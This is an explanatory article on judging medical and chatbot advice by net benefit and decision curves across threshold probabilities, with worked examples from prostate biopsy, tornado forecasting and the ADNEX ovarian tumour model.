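# Evaluating AI advice by net benefit across decision thresholds

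## Why accuracy is not enough to judge advice

Net benefit measures the good that a prediction or recommendation does minus the harm of its mistakes. It comes from medical statistics, where researchers use it to decide whether a test or risk model should guide treatment. People disagree about how much harm each kind of mistake does, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of views about that harm, in a graph called a decision curve. The same method suits any system that tells people whether to act, including a chatbot that people ask about their symptoms.

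Suppose a person with chest pain asks an AI system whether to go to hospital now or wait until morning. The person either needs hospital treatment tonight or does not, and the system gives one of two answers, so there are four possible results.

| | Needs treatment tonight | Does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: go now | True positive: treatment in time | False positive: a needless trip |
| Advice: wait | False negative: a missed case | True negative: a night at home |

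Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A missed case and a needless trip to the hospital lower it by the same amount, so it is poorly suited to judging advice about chest pain, where a missed case can do much more harm.

### The threshold probability

Suppose the person has a probability p of needing treatment tonight. Let B be the benefit of going rather than waiting for someone who needs treatment, and let H be the harm of going rather than waiting for someone who does not. Going brings a gain of B with probability p and a loss of H with probability 1 − p. On average, then, it is better to go when

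p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B).

The quantity on the right is the threshold probability, t, which is the lowest probability of the outcome at which this person would choose to act. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so nobody has to assign a value to a heart attack or a wasted evening. The person only has to say how many times worse a missed case is than a needless action. That number is the cost ratio, r = B/H, and t = 1/(1 + r).

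With a cost ratio of 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the person should go only if the illness is at least as likely as not. A cost ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 0.1, and a cost ratio of 19 gives 0.05. One can also work out the ratio from what people are willing to do. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) imagine a urologist who would biopsy no more than ten men to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Nine of those biopsies would be needless, so this urologist has a cost ratio of 9 and a threshold of 0.1. A colleague willing to do up to twenty has a cost ratio of 19 and a threshold of 0.05.

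B is the benefit of acting, not the severity of the disease. If the hospital can do little for a condition, B is small and the threshold is high, even if the condition is severe. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten and causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients who take it. The drug breaks even for a patient with a 10% risk of heart attack, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented one heart attack in five, with the same side effect, the threshold would be 5%.

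### Accuracy is the case of equal costs

The total harm from a set of recommendations is the number of needless actions plus r times the number of missed cases, where r is the harm of a missed case relative to that of a needless action. When r is 1, the total equals the number of errors, so the more accurate system does less harm. If r has any other value, a system can make fewer errors than another and still do more harm.

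The 2016 article illustrates this with a hypothetical biopsy study. A hundred men have raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, and 25 of them have high-grade cancer. Doctors currently biopsy all of them, which finds every cancer but leads to 75 needless biopsies. Using a new marker, they would biopsy 72 men, 22 of them with cancer, so there would be 50 needless biopsies and 3 missed cancers. The marker is much more accurate, since it is right about 47 of the 100 men, while biopsying everyone is right for only 25.

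| Cost ratio | Threshold | Harm with the marker (50 + 3r) | Harm if all have a biopsy | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 53 | 75 | Marker |
| 9 | 0.1 | 77 | 75 | Biopsy for all |
| 19 | 0.05 | 107 | 75 | Biopsy for all |

The marker spares 25 men a needless biopsy but misses 3 cancers. This tradeoff is worthwhile only for someone who considers a missed cancer less than about 8.3 times as bad as a needless biopsy, which corresponds to a decision threshold above roughly 11%.

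*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result in terms of regret, the average loss from a model's errors at a threshold t compared with perfect decisions. Regret is t times the share of people who are false positives plus (1 − t) times the share who are false negatives. At t = 0.5 both weights are one half, so regret is half the error rate and accuracy equals 1 minus twice the regret.

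This identity holds whatever cut-off produced the recommendations. A system that sends people to hospital at a 10% risk, as its users would want, therefore loses accuracy with every unnecessary trip, including those the users would have accepted in advance. The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. Flores and colleagues point out that optimising for accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

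### Discrimination and calibration

Many models give a probability and leave the recommendation to someone else. Researchers usually judge such models on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk of a condition should have it.

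Five callers are enough for an example.

| Stated probability | 80% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs treatment tonight | yes | no | yes | no | no |

There are six ways to pair a caller who needs treatment with one who does not, and in five of them the model gives the higher probability to the caller who needs it. The exception pairs the 40% caller, who needs treatment, with the 50% caller, who does not. Five out of six, or 0.83, is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). An AUROC of 0.5 means the model ranks callers no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. The curve plots the share of callers needing treatment who are sent to hospital against the share of the others who are sent there, as the cut-off falls from 100% to 0. A cut-off of 80% sends one of the two callers who need treatment and none of the other three. A cut-off of 40% sends both, along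 with one of the other three. The five probabilities average 40% and two of the five callers need treatment, so predictions and outcomes agree at least on average. A real check of calibration would need far more callers.

Dividing every probability by ten keeps the callers in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the highest stated risk is now 8%, so a person with a threshold of 10% would stay at home whatever the illness, and both callers who need treatment would miss it. The 2019 guide makes this point with a patient at 40% risk who is told the risk is 4% and declines a biopsy. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful advice either. A model that gives all five callers a probability of 40% matches the observed frequency exactly, but it gives everybody the same advice.

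The original probabilities also show that equally accurate advice can differ in how much harm it does. With a cut-off of 10%, four callers go to hospital, two of them needlessly, and nobody who needs treatment stays at home. With a cut-off of 50%, two callers go, one of them needlessly, and one who needs treatment stays at home. Both sets of advice are 60% accurate. If a needless trip counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed treatment as 9, the total harm is 2 with the lower cut-off and 10 with the higher one.

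Good discrimination and calibration don't establish whether anyone should use a model. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) ask how high an AUROC has to be to justify using a model in the clinic. That question can't be answered without considering the consequences of the decision. They also describe a new test that raises specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) by 10% and lowers sensitivity (the share of sick people it catches) by 5%. If these are percentage points and 100 in 1,000 people are sick, the new test spares 90 healthy people a false alarm but misses 5 more sick people. It is the better test for anyone who considers a missed case less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and the worse one for anyone who considers it more than 18 times as bad.

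*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* cites two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy, one with an AUROC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, the other with an AUROC of 0.61. A doctor cannot choose between them on AUROC and calibration alone, because there is no common scale for weighing a better ranking against worse probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend reporting the AUROC and a calibration plot because both help to explain how a model performs. But they say that no value of the AUROC makes a model "useful", and that good discrimination and calibration together do not show that it can aid decisions.

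### What researchers report in practice

To find out which measures people use, Flores and colleagues collected 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), which covers the whole field; FAccT, which covers the fairness, accountability and transparency of computer systems; and CHIL, which covers machine learning in health. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read each paper and record whether it involved a binary classifier (a model that sorts cases into two classes) and which measures it reported. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reviewed the papers Haiku had picked out, and the researchers checked a few by hand.

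Among the papers with binary classifiers, accuracy was the most commonly reported measure at ICML (55.8% of papers) and FAccT (61.3%). At CHIL, the health conference, 78.8% reported the AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score when they report the true probabilities. The best known are log loss and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The article also gives a figure of under 5%, but applies it to log loss in one passage and to proper scoring rules at ICML in another.

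The figures for accuracy and the AUROC look reliable, and the hand checks supported them. The figures for rarer measures are less certain. Haiku was instructed to look for the Brier score and net benefit, but the list of names it could use in its final summary included neither, so the survey may have undercounted them. An ICML paper that proposes a new training method usually doesn't advise anyone, and accuracy may be a good way to show that the method works. The problem arises when accuracy is used as evidence that people should follow a system's recommendations.

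### From tornado forecasts to decision curves

In 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

*Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) gives the full table for Finley's forecasts: 28 tornadoes forecast correctly, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Always forecasting "no tornado" would miss all 51 tornadoes and raise no false alarms. Finley's forecasts catch 28 more tornadoes but raise 72 more false alarms, so they do less harm for anyone who thinks a missed tornado is more than about 2.6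 times as bad as a false alarm, which is presumably almost everybody.

The logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce replied to Finley the same year in a two-page paper, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. The better known of its two formulas is the share of tornadoes caught minus the share of tornado-free periods with a false alarm, which comes to 0.523 for Finley. Ebert and Milne consider it the only adequate skill score in the literature for rare and severe events. It may well be an adequate measure of a forecaster's skill, but it too fixes how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Medical researchers call the same quantity the Youden index, and Van Calster and colleagues object that anyone who picks a threshold to maximise it has implicitly set the threshold equal to the prevalence, the share of cases in which the outcome is present. In Finley's data the prevalence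 is 1.8%, so one missed tornado counts as much as 54 false alarms. People in tornado country might agree with that weighting, but it comes from how rare tornadoes are, not from anyone's judgement of how harmful it is to miss one.

Peirce's other formula does not fix the weights. Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019), in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, write it as the profit from a true positive times the number of true positives, minus the loss from a false positive times the number of false positives, all divided by the number of forecasts. However, one seldom knows the profit or the loss. Anders Ångström's 1922 work on weather warnings had a similar structure, with a cost C of taking precautions and a loss L from being caught without them. Precautions are worth taking when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, which is the threshold probability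 in different notation.

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) sought a method that took account of clinical consequences but needed only the data on which researchers test a model. A full decision analysis requires separate figures for the costs and harms of every outcome, and few researchers have them. Vickers and Elkin instead inferred how a patient weighs the two errors from the threshold, t, at which that patient would opt for treatment. Dividing Peirce's formula by the profit and replacing the ratio of loss to profit with t/(1 − t) gives net benefit. When the threshold fits the person's values, it gives the same net benefit as a full set of utilities, as *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* shows by calculating both for a prostate biopsy decision.

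Evaluators can calculate net benefit at many thresholds instead of one, which lets them account for differences between patients. The 2019 guide describes a younger patient with school-age children, who badly wants any lethal cancer found early, and an older one whose doctor doubts the value of early detection at that age. Their thresholds may be far apart without either patient being mistaken. Reporting accuracy means treating a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad for both patients. Choosing other fixed weights for these errors still applies one ratio to both patients, and averaging over ratios to get a single score requires deciding how much each ratio counts. The question is how to judge advice when its users' values are unknown or disputed, and whether reporting results over a range of thresholds serves those users better than making any of these choices for them.

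## Defining the decision and the range of thresholds

The reasonable range of thresholds depends on the decision. Someone might go to hospital at a 5% risk of a heart attack, but want to be nearly certain of a diagnosis before agreeing to major surgery. So before scoring advice, an evaluator has to specify which action the system advises, which outcome makes that action right, who receives the advice, and what those people would do without it.

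In *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023), Vickers lists failure to specify the decision as the first error. If a study of a cancer model doesn't say whether doctors would use it to order biopsies or to plan surgery, readers can't tell how much harm a false positive would do. Vickers makes an exception for general prognostic models. A cancer patient who asks how long they have left may use the answer to decide whether to retire, start a project or visit their children, so there is no single decision to specify.

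The action can be to withhold a treatment. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues give the example of palliative surgery for advanced cancer, where the predicted outcome is death within three months. The action is to avoid surgery and give supportive care, and a true positive is a patient spared an operation shortly before death.

The outcome should be what would happen if the person did not act. Otherwise a man who takes a statin and never has a heart attack looks like a false positive, even if the drug prevented the attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* that the developers of SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk, did not account for preventive treatment that people started during the study. The model's predictions may therefore mix treated and untreated risks.

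The population matters because the same symptoms or test result can mean different risks in different groups. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes a marker that has the same distribution among sick people in two populations, and the same distribution among healthy people in both. A marker value of 1 means a risk of 1.6% where the disease affects 1% of people, and 15.5% where it affects 10%. At a threshold of 10%, a person with that value should act in the second population but not in the first. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain from home are probably less ill than people already in an emergency department, so testing the chatbot on hospital records may reveal little about its advice to people at home.

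### What to compare the advice with

Treat all and treat none are the usual comparators, and one of them is often what doctors already do. Urologists commonly biopsy every man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen and leave men with low levels alone. Advice has to beat both policies to be worth following. The 2019 guide cites a prostate model that did worse than a biopsy for every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

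Where doctors already use a rule or an older model, the new system should also beat it. Vickers and colleagues describe a British study in which QRISK, a model of cardiovascular risk, had a higher net benefit than the well-established Framingham model. At one widely used cut-off, the Framingham model's net benefit was zero or negative, so doctors would have done at least as well by treating nobody.

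For a chatbot, the most important comparator is often a person deciding alone or with a search engine. That person also either goes to hospital or stays at home, so an evaluator can count true and false positives in the same way. A chatbot could have a higher net benefit than both "treat all" and "treat none" but a lower one than people deciding without it. To check for this, the evaluator has to collect decisions people make without the chatbot on the same cases.

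### Turning advice into actions

A chatbot gives written advice instead of the number a risk model produces, so an evaluator needs a rule that sorts each answer into "go now" or "wait", preferably one written before anybody reads the answers. "Call an ambulance" means go now, and "See a doctor tomorrow if it hasn't eased" means wait. "Go to hospital if the pain spreads to your arm" means go now if the pain has already spread and wait if it hasn't. Two people should apply the rule separately to some of the answers, because disagreement between them would show that the advice is ambiguous to users as well.

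Sometimes one code has to cover several actions. *Development, validation and clinical usefulness of a prognostic model for relapse* groups stronger drugs, stem cell transplantation and other options together as a "more active approach", which patients with multiple sclerosis might consider if their risk of relapse within two years is high enough. Grouping the options makes the calculation possible, but a transplant and a change of drug carry different harms. A single threshold can't describe both choices for a patient who would want the stronger drug at a 30% risk of relapse but a transplant only at 70%.

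Once the evaluator has coded the answers, a system that gives no probabilities has a single operating point, meaning one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate, which is enough to calculate net benefit at every threshold. The 2019 guide describes a hypothetical yes-or-no test for high-grade prostate cancer that detects 40% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of men without the disease. If 100 men in 1,000 have the cancer, the test leads to 40 useful biopsies and 90 needless ones. Its net benefit per 1,000 men at threshold t is therefore 40 − 90 × t/(1 − t), and biopsying everyone gives 100 − 900 × t/(1 − t).

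| Threshold | Test | Biopsy for all | Biopsy for none | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.3 | 52.6 | 0 | Biopsy for all |
| 10% | 30 | 0 | 0 | Test |
| 20% | 17.5 | −125 | 0 | Test |

The test is the best of the three for anyone with a threshold between about 7% and 31%. It leads to the same 130 biopsies in every row, and only the weight on the needless ones changes. A model that gives probabilities is more flexible, because a cautious patient can act on a lower probability than a relaxed one, whereas a bare recommendation gives both the same advice. The evaluator can find out which of them that advice suits, but not whether the system could have advised either of them better. If a chatbot changes its advice when users say how they feel about needless trips, each stated preference produces a new operating point that the evaluator has to measure separately.

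### Three reasons for using a range

Evaluators may use a range of thresholds because they don't know what users value, because users differ, or because people dispute what one shared policy should weigh. Papers often don't distinguish these reasons, although a range doesn't suit all three equally well. For instance, *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) mentions patients' preferences and disagreement between clinicians in the same parenthesis.

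Using a range of thresholds works best when the evaluator lacks information about the users' values. Kerr and colleagues note that if everyone agreed to prescribe statins above a 20% risk of a cardiovascular event within five years, one threshold would be enough. Without such agreement, the evaluator can check whether the same option is best at every plausible threshold. If it is, knowing the users' values would not change the choice. If the best option changes at 11%, as it does for the prostate marker in the previous section, the evaluator can ask whether these users would act at a risk below 11%.

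When users have different thresholds, comparing options across a range of thresholds can show that one option is best for all of them, but only if the users are alike in other ways. Kerr and colleagues construct an example with two groups, whose thresholds are 40% and 60%. Two models look almost equally good for both groups on curves for the whole population, but not on separate curves for each group.

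| Net benefit | Model I | Model II, whole population | Model II, within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with a 40% threshold | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Group with a 60% threshold | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.191 |

Model I performs identically in both groups, so its curve for the whole population is correct for each. Model II is much worse than Model I for one group and much better for the other. Kerr and colleagues therefore want a separate curve for each group with its own threshold. They add that the curves are not useful if every patient has a personal benefit and cost. That seems too strong, because if people's thresholds are unrelated to their risks and to how well the model works for them, the curve for the whole population is still a fair guide at each threshold. An evaluator should check this assumption, since older patients often have both higher risks and different views about surgery.

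The check is difficult in small groups. Wang and colleagues report that Vickers and others have therefore recommended starting with the whole population. They suggest calculating net benefit within groups that are large or likely to differ in how much they gain from treatment. If the same option is best in every group, the groups' different stakes cannot reverse the overall result. In their example, using SCORE2 at a 3% threshold is better for women than treating everyone, but slightly worse for men, so the overall result needs more careful interpretation.

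People may also disagree about a shared policy. A health service may have to choose one chatbot for everyone, or one risk at which to offer tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, for which experts have proposed thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Comparing systems across the range of disputed thresholds can show whether the disagreement affects the choice. If one system is best throughout, both sides can support it without agreeing on a threshold. If not, the results show which side would lose from each choice, but not which side is right. As Kerr and colleagues point out, data on risks and outcomes contain no information about the benefits and drawbacks of acting. Fixing those values in advance would identify one best system, but only by assuming the answer to the dispute.

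### Asking people for their thresholds

Few people can say at what probability of cancer they would want a biopsy. An easier question is how many biopsies they would accept to find one cancer, as with the two urologists in the previous section. The reciprocal of that number is the threshold probability. For chest pain, one could ask how many people should go to hospital for one of them to get urgent treatment.

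In their 2016 article, Vickers and colleagues show how a urologist might arrive at a range for prostate biopsy:

- **Usual practice:** the urologist's own threshold is about 10%, but some colleagues might do a biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%.
- **Lower limit, 5%:** this is about the risk of an average 70-year-old, and doctors don't biopsy almost every 70-year-old. About 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and the urologist thinks the risk of cancer should be higher than that.
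- **Upper limit, 20%:** older patients and people who dislike medical procedures might wait until the risk is 15%, but few would refuse at more than 20%.

Using a threshold of 5% means treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and using 20% means treating it as 4 times as bad. The urologist only needs to rule out unreasonable thresholds, not find the correct one. Comparing the risk of cancer with the risk of infection is one of the weaker ways to do this, because it assumes that an infection is about as bad as a delay in finding the cancer, and a patient could reasonably disagree. The limits also depend on the procedure. The 2019 guide describes a threshold of 2% or 3% as hard to justify for prostate biopsy but plausible for skin cancer, where a biopsy is much less risky, while researchers studying ovarian tumours have used a range of 5% to 40%.

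Vickers and colleagues say that patients need not take part in setting the range, because the person who sets it can allow for differences between patients. This may be good enough when that person is a urologist who has talked to hundreds of patients. It is less convincing for a public chatbot, whose developers may know little about its users, and least convincing when values are in dispute. A man who would accept 30 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of about 3%, which is outside the urologist's range. In a dispute, the range should include the views of every serious party, even though fewer systems will then have the highest net benefit across the whole range.

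Vickers and colleagues argue that if nobody has any idea of a reasonable threshold, the model is useless anyway, because nobody can act on a 40% risk without knowing whether that is high or low. This argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that just says "go to hospital", because people can follow that advice without thinking about a threshold. Someone still has to judge whether the chatbot's balance of needless trips and missed cases is acceptable.

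### Choosing the range before seeing the results

An evaluator who sees the results first can choose the thresholds at which the favoured system wins. Vickers's list of errors includes a decision curve for a cancer model that does well at thresholds between 25% and 50%. A typical threshold for biopsy is around 10%, where the model does worse than biopsying everyone, so doctors should not use it. Some researchers would mistakenly conclude that doctors should use it at thresholds between 25% and 50%. A separate error on the list is to ignore such a result and declare that the model "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities".

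A very wide range can include thresholds that are irrelevant to the decision. Vickers sees no point in reporting a cancer model at a threshold of 80%, since no reasonable person would demand an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. Also, no imperfect set of recommendations can have the highest net benefit across the whole range from 0 to 100%. Any set that misses even one case has a lower net benefit than treat all at thresholds close to 0, and any set with a false alarm has a lower net benefit than treat none at thresholds close to 100%.

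Some researchers use the curve to choose the threshold. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, for example, defines the optimal threshold as the one with the highest net benefit. The prostate marker from the 2016 article shows why this is a mistake. Its net benefit is 16.4% at a threshold of 10% and 19.4% at 5%, although in both cases the same 72 men have a biopsy and doctors find the same 22 cancers. Net benefit is higher at 5% only because each needless biopsy counts for less. Kerr and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit usually leads to a very low one, since net benefit tends to fall as the threshold rises.

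*Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) reports that net benefit was best at a threshold of about 0.5 and concludes that the model offers the greatest clinical advantage there. A threshold of 0.5 means that missing a metastasis is no worse than a needless intervention, which is a judgement about patients' interests and cannot come from the scans. If "best" refers to the model's lead over treat all and treat none, a well-calibrated model's lead is always largest where the threshold equals the prevalence, because the two policies are equally good there. Choosing the threshold this way makes the weights depend on how common the disease is, which is also the flaw in Peirce's skill score. The model beat both policies at thresholds between about 0.30 and 0.75, which is useful to know if the doctors who would use it have thresholds in that range.

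### Decisions that share a quota

So far, each person's decision has been independent of the others. But if an intensive care unit has three free beds, a fourth patient cannot have one, however high their risk. Flores and colleagues recommend ranking measures for such cases. If the number of beds is known, one can use precision (the share of the chosen patients who need a bed) or recall (the share of patients needing a bed who get one). If the number varies, they recommend the AUROC.

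With a fixed quota, disagreement about how to weigh false positives against missed cases no longer affects which model is better. Suppose one model fills the three beds with two patients who need them and one who doesn't, and another fills them with one who does and two who don't. The first has more true positives and fewer false positives, so it is better at every weighting. This holds only if the hospital should fill every bed. If only one patient's risk is above the threshold, the other two beds should stay empty, and the threshold matters again.

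Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much net benefit a hospital can achieve with the beds it has, which they call the realized net benefit. A limit of three beds reduces it. The hospital can recover some of the loss by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but false positives in those beds carry a heavier penalty. Chatbots usually advise people one at a time and cannot rank them against everyone else who is ill at the same time, so it makes more sense to treat their advice as independent decisions and count crowding as part of the harm of a needless trip.

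### Decisions with more than two options

A person with chest pain can go to hospital, see a doctor later in the week or stay at home. An evaluator can split this choice into two yes-or-no decisions, whether to go to hospital now and whether to seek any care at all. Each decision has its own outcome and its own range of thresholds.

Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, use two ranges of thresholds for patients with acute diarrhoea in Bangladesh, who had severe, some or no dehydration. For severe dehydration, which requires a hospital stay and intravenous fluids, the thresholds run from 5% to 15%. For any dehydration they run from 60% to 80%, which counts a needless treatment as 1.5 to 4 times as bad as a missed case. The higher range reflects the milder illness, and they note that needless treatment can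 be costly where resources are scarce. A parent who can easily give a child extra fluids might choose a much lower threshold, and the results for 60% to 80% would be of little use to that parent.

The researchers compared two statistical models, one for children under five and one for everyone older, with the World Health Organization's rules, which only assign patients to a category. The models had a higher net benefit than the rules, treating everyone, or treating no one throughout both ranges of thresholds. To get a single score, the researchers divided net benefit by prevalence, averaged it over assumed distributions of thresholds, and gave severe dehydration about twice the weight of any dehydration. A perfect model would score 100%. The model for young children scored 38% to 52%, depending on the assumed thresholds, and the other model 47% to 64%. The single score was not needed to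 choose between the options, because both models had the higher net benefit at every threshold in the ranges. It would matter if a system were better for one decision and worse for the other, but then the choice could depend on weights that people may dispute.

Doctors may also take many different actions in response to one risk. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cardiovascular risk, which can prompt advice on exercise, help with smoking, more frequent check-ups or statins. One cannot simply add up the net benefits of these actions, because each is measured in true positives for its own action. If a lifestyle programme does half as much good as a statin for someone who would otherwise have a heart attack, its net benefit should count half as much.

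The same idea extends to a continuous series of actions, each with its own threshold t. An action contributes B × TP − H × FP, where B is the benefit of acting for someone who needs it, H is the harm of acting for someone who doesn't, and TP and FP are true and false positives per person. The threshold fixes only the ratio of B to H, so the evaluator also needs a weight for how much is at stake, w = BH/(B + H). The contribution then equals w × (TP/t − FP/(1 − t)), and the continuous net benefit is the sum of these contributions over all thresholds. For example, an action with B = 9 and H = 1 has a threshold of 10% and a weight of 0.9. If both the benefit and the harm were a tenth as large, the threshold would still be 10%, but the weight would be 0.09.

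Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues test this on two models built from the long-running Framingham Heart Study. After talking to a clinician, they chose weights that rise up to a risk of 10%, the level at which British doctors prescribe statins. The model with more predictors scored 8.2 true positives per 100 people and the simpler one 7.7. The researchers recommend reporting this score alongside the decision curve, and using it when the possible actions vary gradually. When the decisions are distinct, such as going to hospital or seeing a doctor later in the week, a single score could hide that different systems are better for different decisions.

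## Calculating net benefit and reading a decision curve

Once an evaluator has defined the decision and chosen a range of thresholds, the calculation needs only three counts: the number of cases (n), the true positives (TP) and the false positives (FP). At a threshold probability t,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP/n is the share of all cases in which the advice to act was right, and FP/n is the share in which it was needless. The last term, t/(1 − t), is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. It equals 1 divided by the cost ratio, so at a threshold of 10% each false positive cancels one ninth of a true positive.

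Net benefit is measured in true positives per person. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cases in every 100 people with no false positives. The treat-none strategy always has a net benefit of 0, and perfect advice has a net benefit equal to the prevalence. The formula has no separate terms for missed cases and true negatives, but it still accounts for them, since each missed case reduces the number of true positives and each true negative reduces the number of false positives.

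When a model gives probabilities, the evaluator counts everyone with a stated probability at or above the threshold t as a positive, then uses the same t to weight the false positives.

### ADNEX at a threshold of 10%

The ADNEX model uses ultrasound findings, age and other information to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. For women already scheduled for surgery, it can help surgeons choose between an advanced operation, suitable for cancer, and a conservative one. Van Calster and colleagues work through data on 894 such women, 434 with cancer and 460 with a benign tumour.

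| | Cancer | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| ADNEX 10% or more: advanced surgery | 414 | 164 |
| ADNEX below 10%: conservative surgery | 20 | 296 |

At this threshold, the exchange rate is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Under the "treat all" strategy, every woman has advanced surgery, which gives 434 true positives and 460 false positives.

- **ADNEX:** 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443
- **Treat all:** 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428

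The difference is 0.0144, which is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no increase in needless operations. This description is odd because the model misses 20 cancers that treating everyone would have caught. Where treating everyone is the usual policy, Vickers and colleagues recommend in their 2019 guide that researchers convert the difference into needless interventions avoided. Multiplying the difference by (1 − t)/t, which is 9 here, gives 0.13, or 13 fewer needless operations per 100 women.

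The table gives the same figure. ADNEX spares 296 women a needless advanced operation and misses 20 cancers, each of which counts as much as 9 needless operations. The net reduction is therefore 296 − 180 = 116 operations among 894 women, or 13 per 100. About 33 women in 100 actually avoid the operation and 2 in 100 have a cancer for which they get too little surgery, but a reader could easily take the net figure to mean that 13 in 100 avoid the operation and no cancers go untreated.

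In theory any gain in net benefit is worth having, but gathering the information for a model can be a burden. Vickers and colleagues describe a way to account for this. The evaluator asks how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the model's net benefit. For ADNEX, an answer of 100 would mean subtracting 0.01, which would leave the model slightly better than treat all, while an answer of 50 would mean subtracting 0.02, which would make treat all better. The burden is probably much smaller than either of these values, because ultrasound is very safe.

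### How clinicians arrived at 5% to 40%

A threshold of 10% is commonly recommended for ADNEX, but not everybody has to accept it. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range of 5% to 40%. The clinicians would always consider a risk below 5% too low to recommend advanced surgery and a risk above 40% too high for the conservative operation. A threshold of 40% means accepting up to 3 needless advanced operations for every 2 cancers treated.

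One can also calculate a threshold from estimates of harm, as Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) do in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% for a woman whose cancer the model misses and 15% for one whose cancer it detects, so the benefit of acting is 80 percentage points. Needless surgery causes severe complications in about 5% of women. The ratio of benefit to harm is 80/5 = 16, which gives a threshold of 1/17, or about 6%. They add that a risk-averse person might go as low as 1%, which is well outside the clinicians' range.

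Other researchers have chosen different limits. *Clinical utility of prediction models for ovarian tumor diagnosis* treats 5% to 30% as reasonable, and a Danish study, *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*, specified 1% to 30% in advance. The Danish range may start lower partly because the researchers were interested in whom to refer to a specialist. Referral is a smaller step than advanced surgery, so a lower threshold makes sense. The range of 5% to 40% reasonably summarizes clinicians' views on one operation, but the threshold of a woman deciding about her own surgery may fall outside it.

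### Reading the curve

A decision curve has the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis, with one line for each policy. The table below gives a few points from such a curve, calculated from the sensitivity and specificity that Wynants and colleagues report for ADNEX in a larger group of 2,403 women, 41% of whom had cancer.

| Threshold | ADNEX, net true positives per 100 women | Treat all | Treat none |
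|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38 | 37 | 0 |
| 10% | 38 | 34 | 0 |
| 20% | 35 | 26 | 0 |
| 31% | 32 | 14 | 0 |
| 41% | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 25 | −18 | 0 |

A person reads a decision curve by finding their own threshold on the horizontal axis and seeing which line is highest at that point. At a threshold of 20%, ADNEX yields 9 more net true positives per 100 women than treating everyone. At 6%, the difference is little more than 1, because someone worried enough about cancer to choose that threshold loses little by having the advanced operation anyway.

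Heights on a decision curve are not comparable across thresholds, as the prostate marker in the previous section showed. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1, while the penalty for a false positive rises with the threshold. This is why the line for ADNEX falls from 38 to 25, and why the area under the curve is hard to interpret as a summary.

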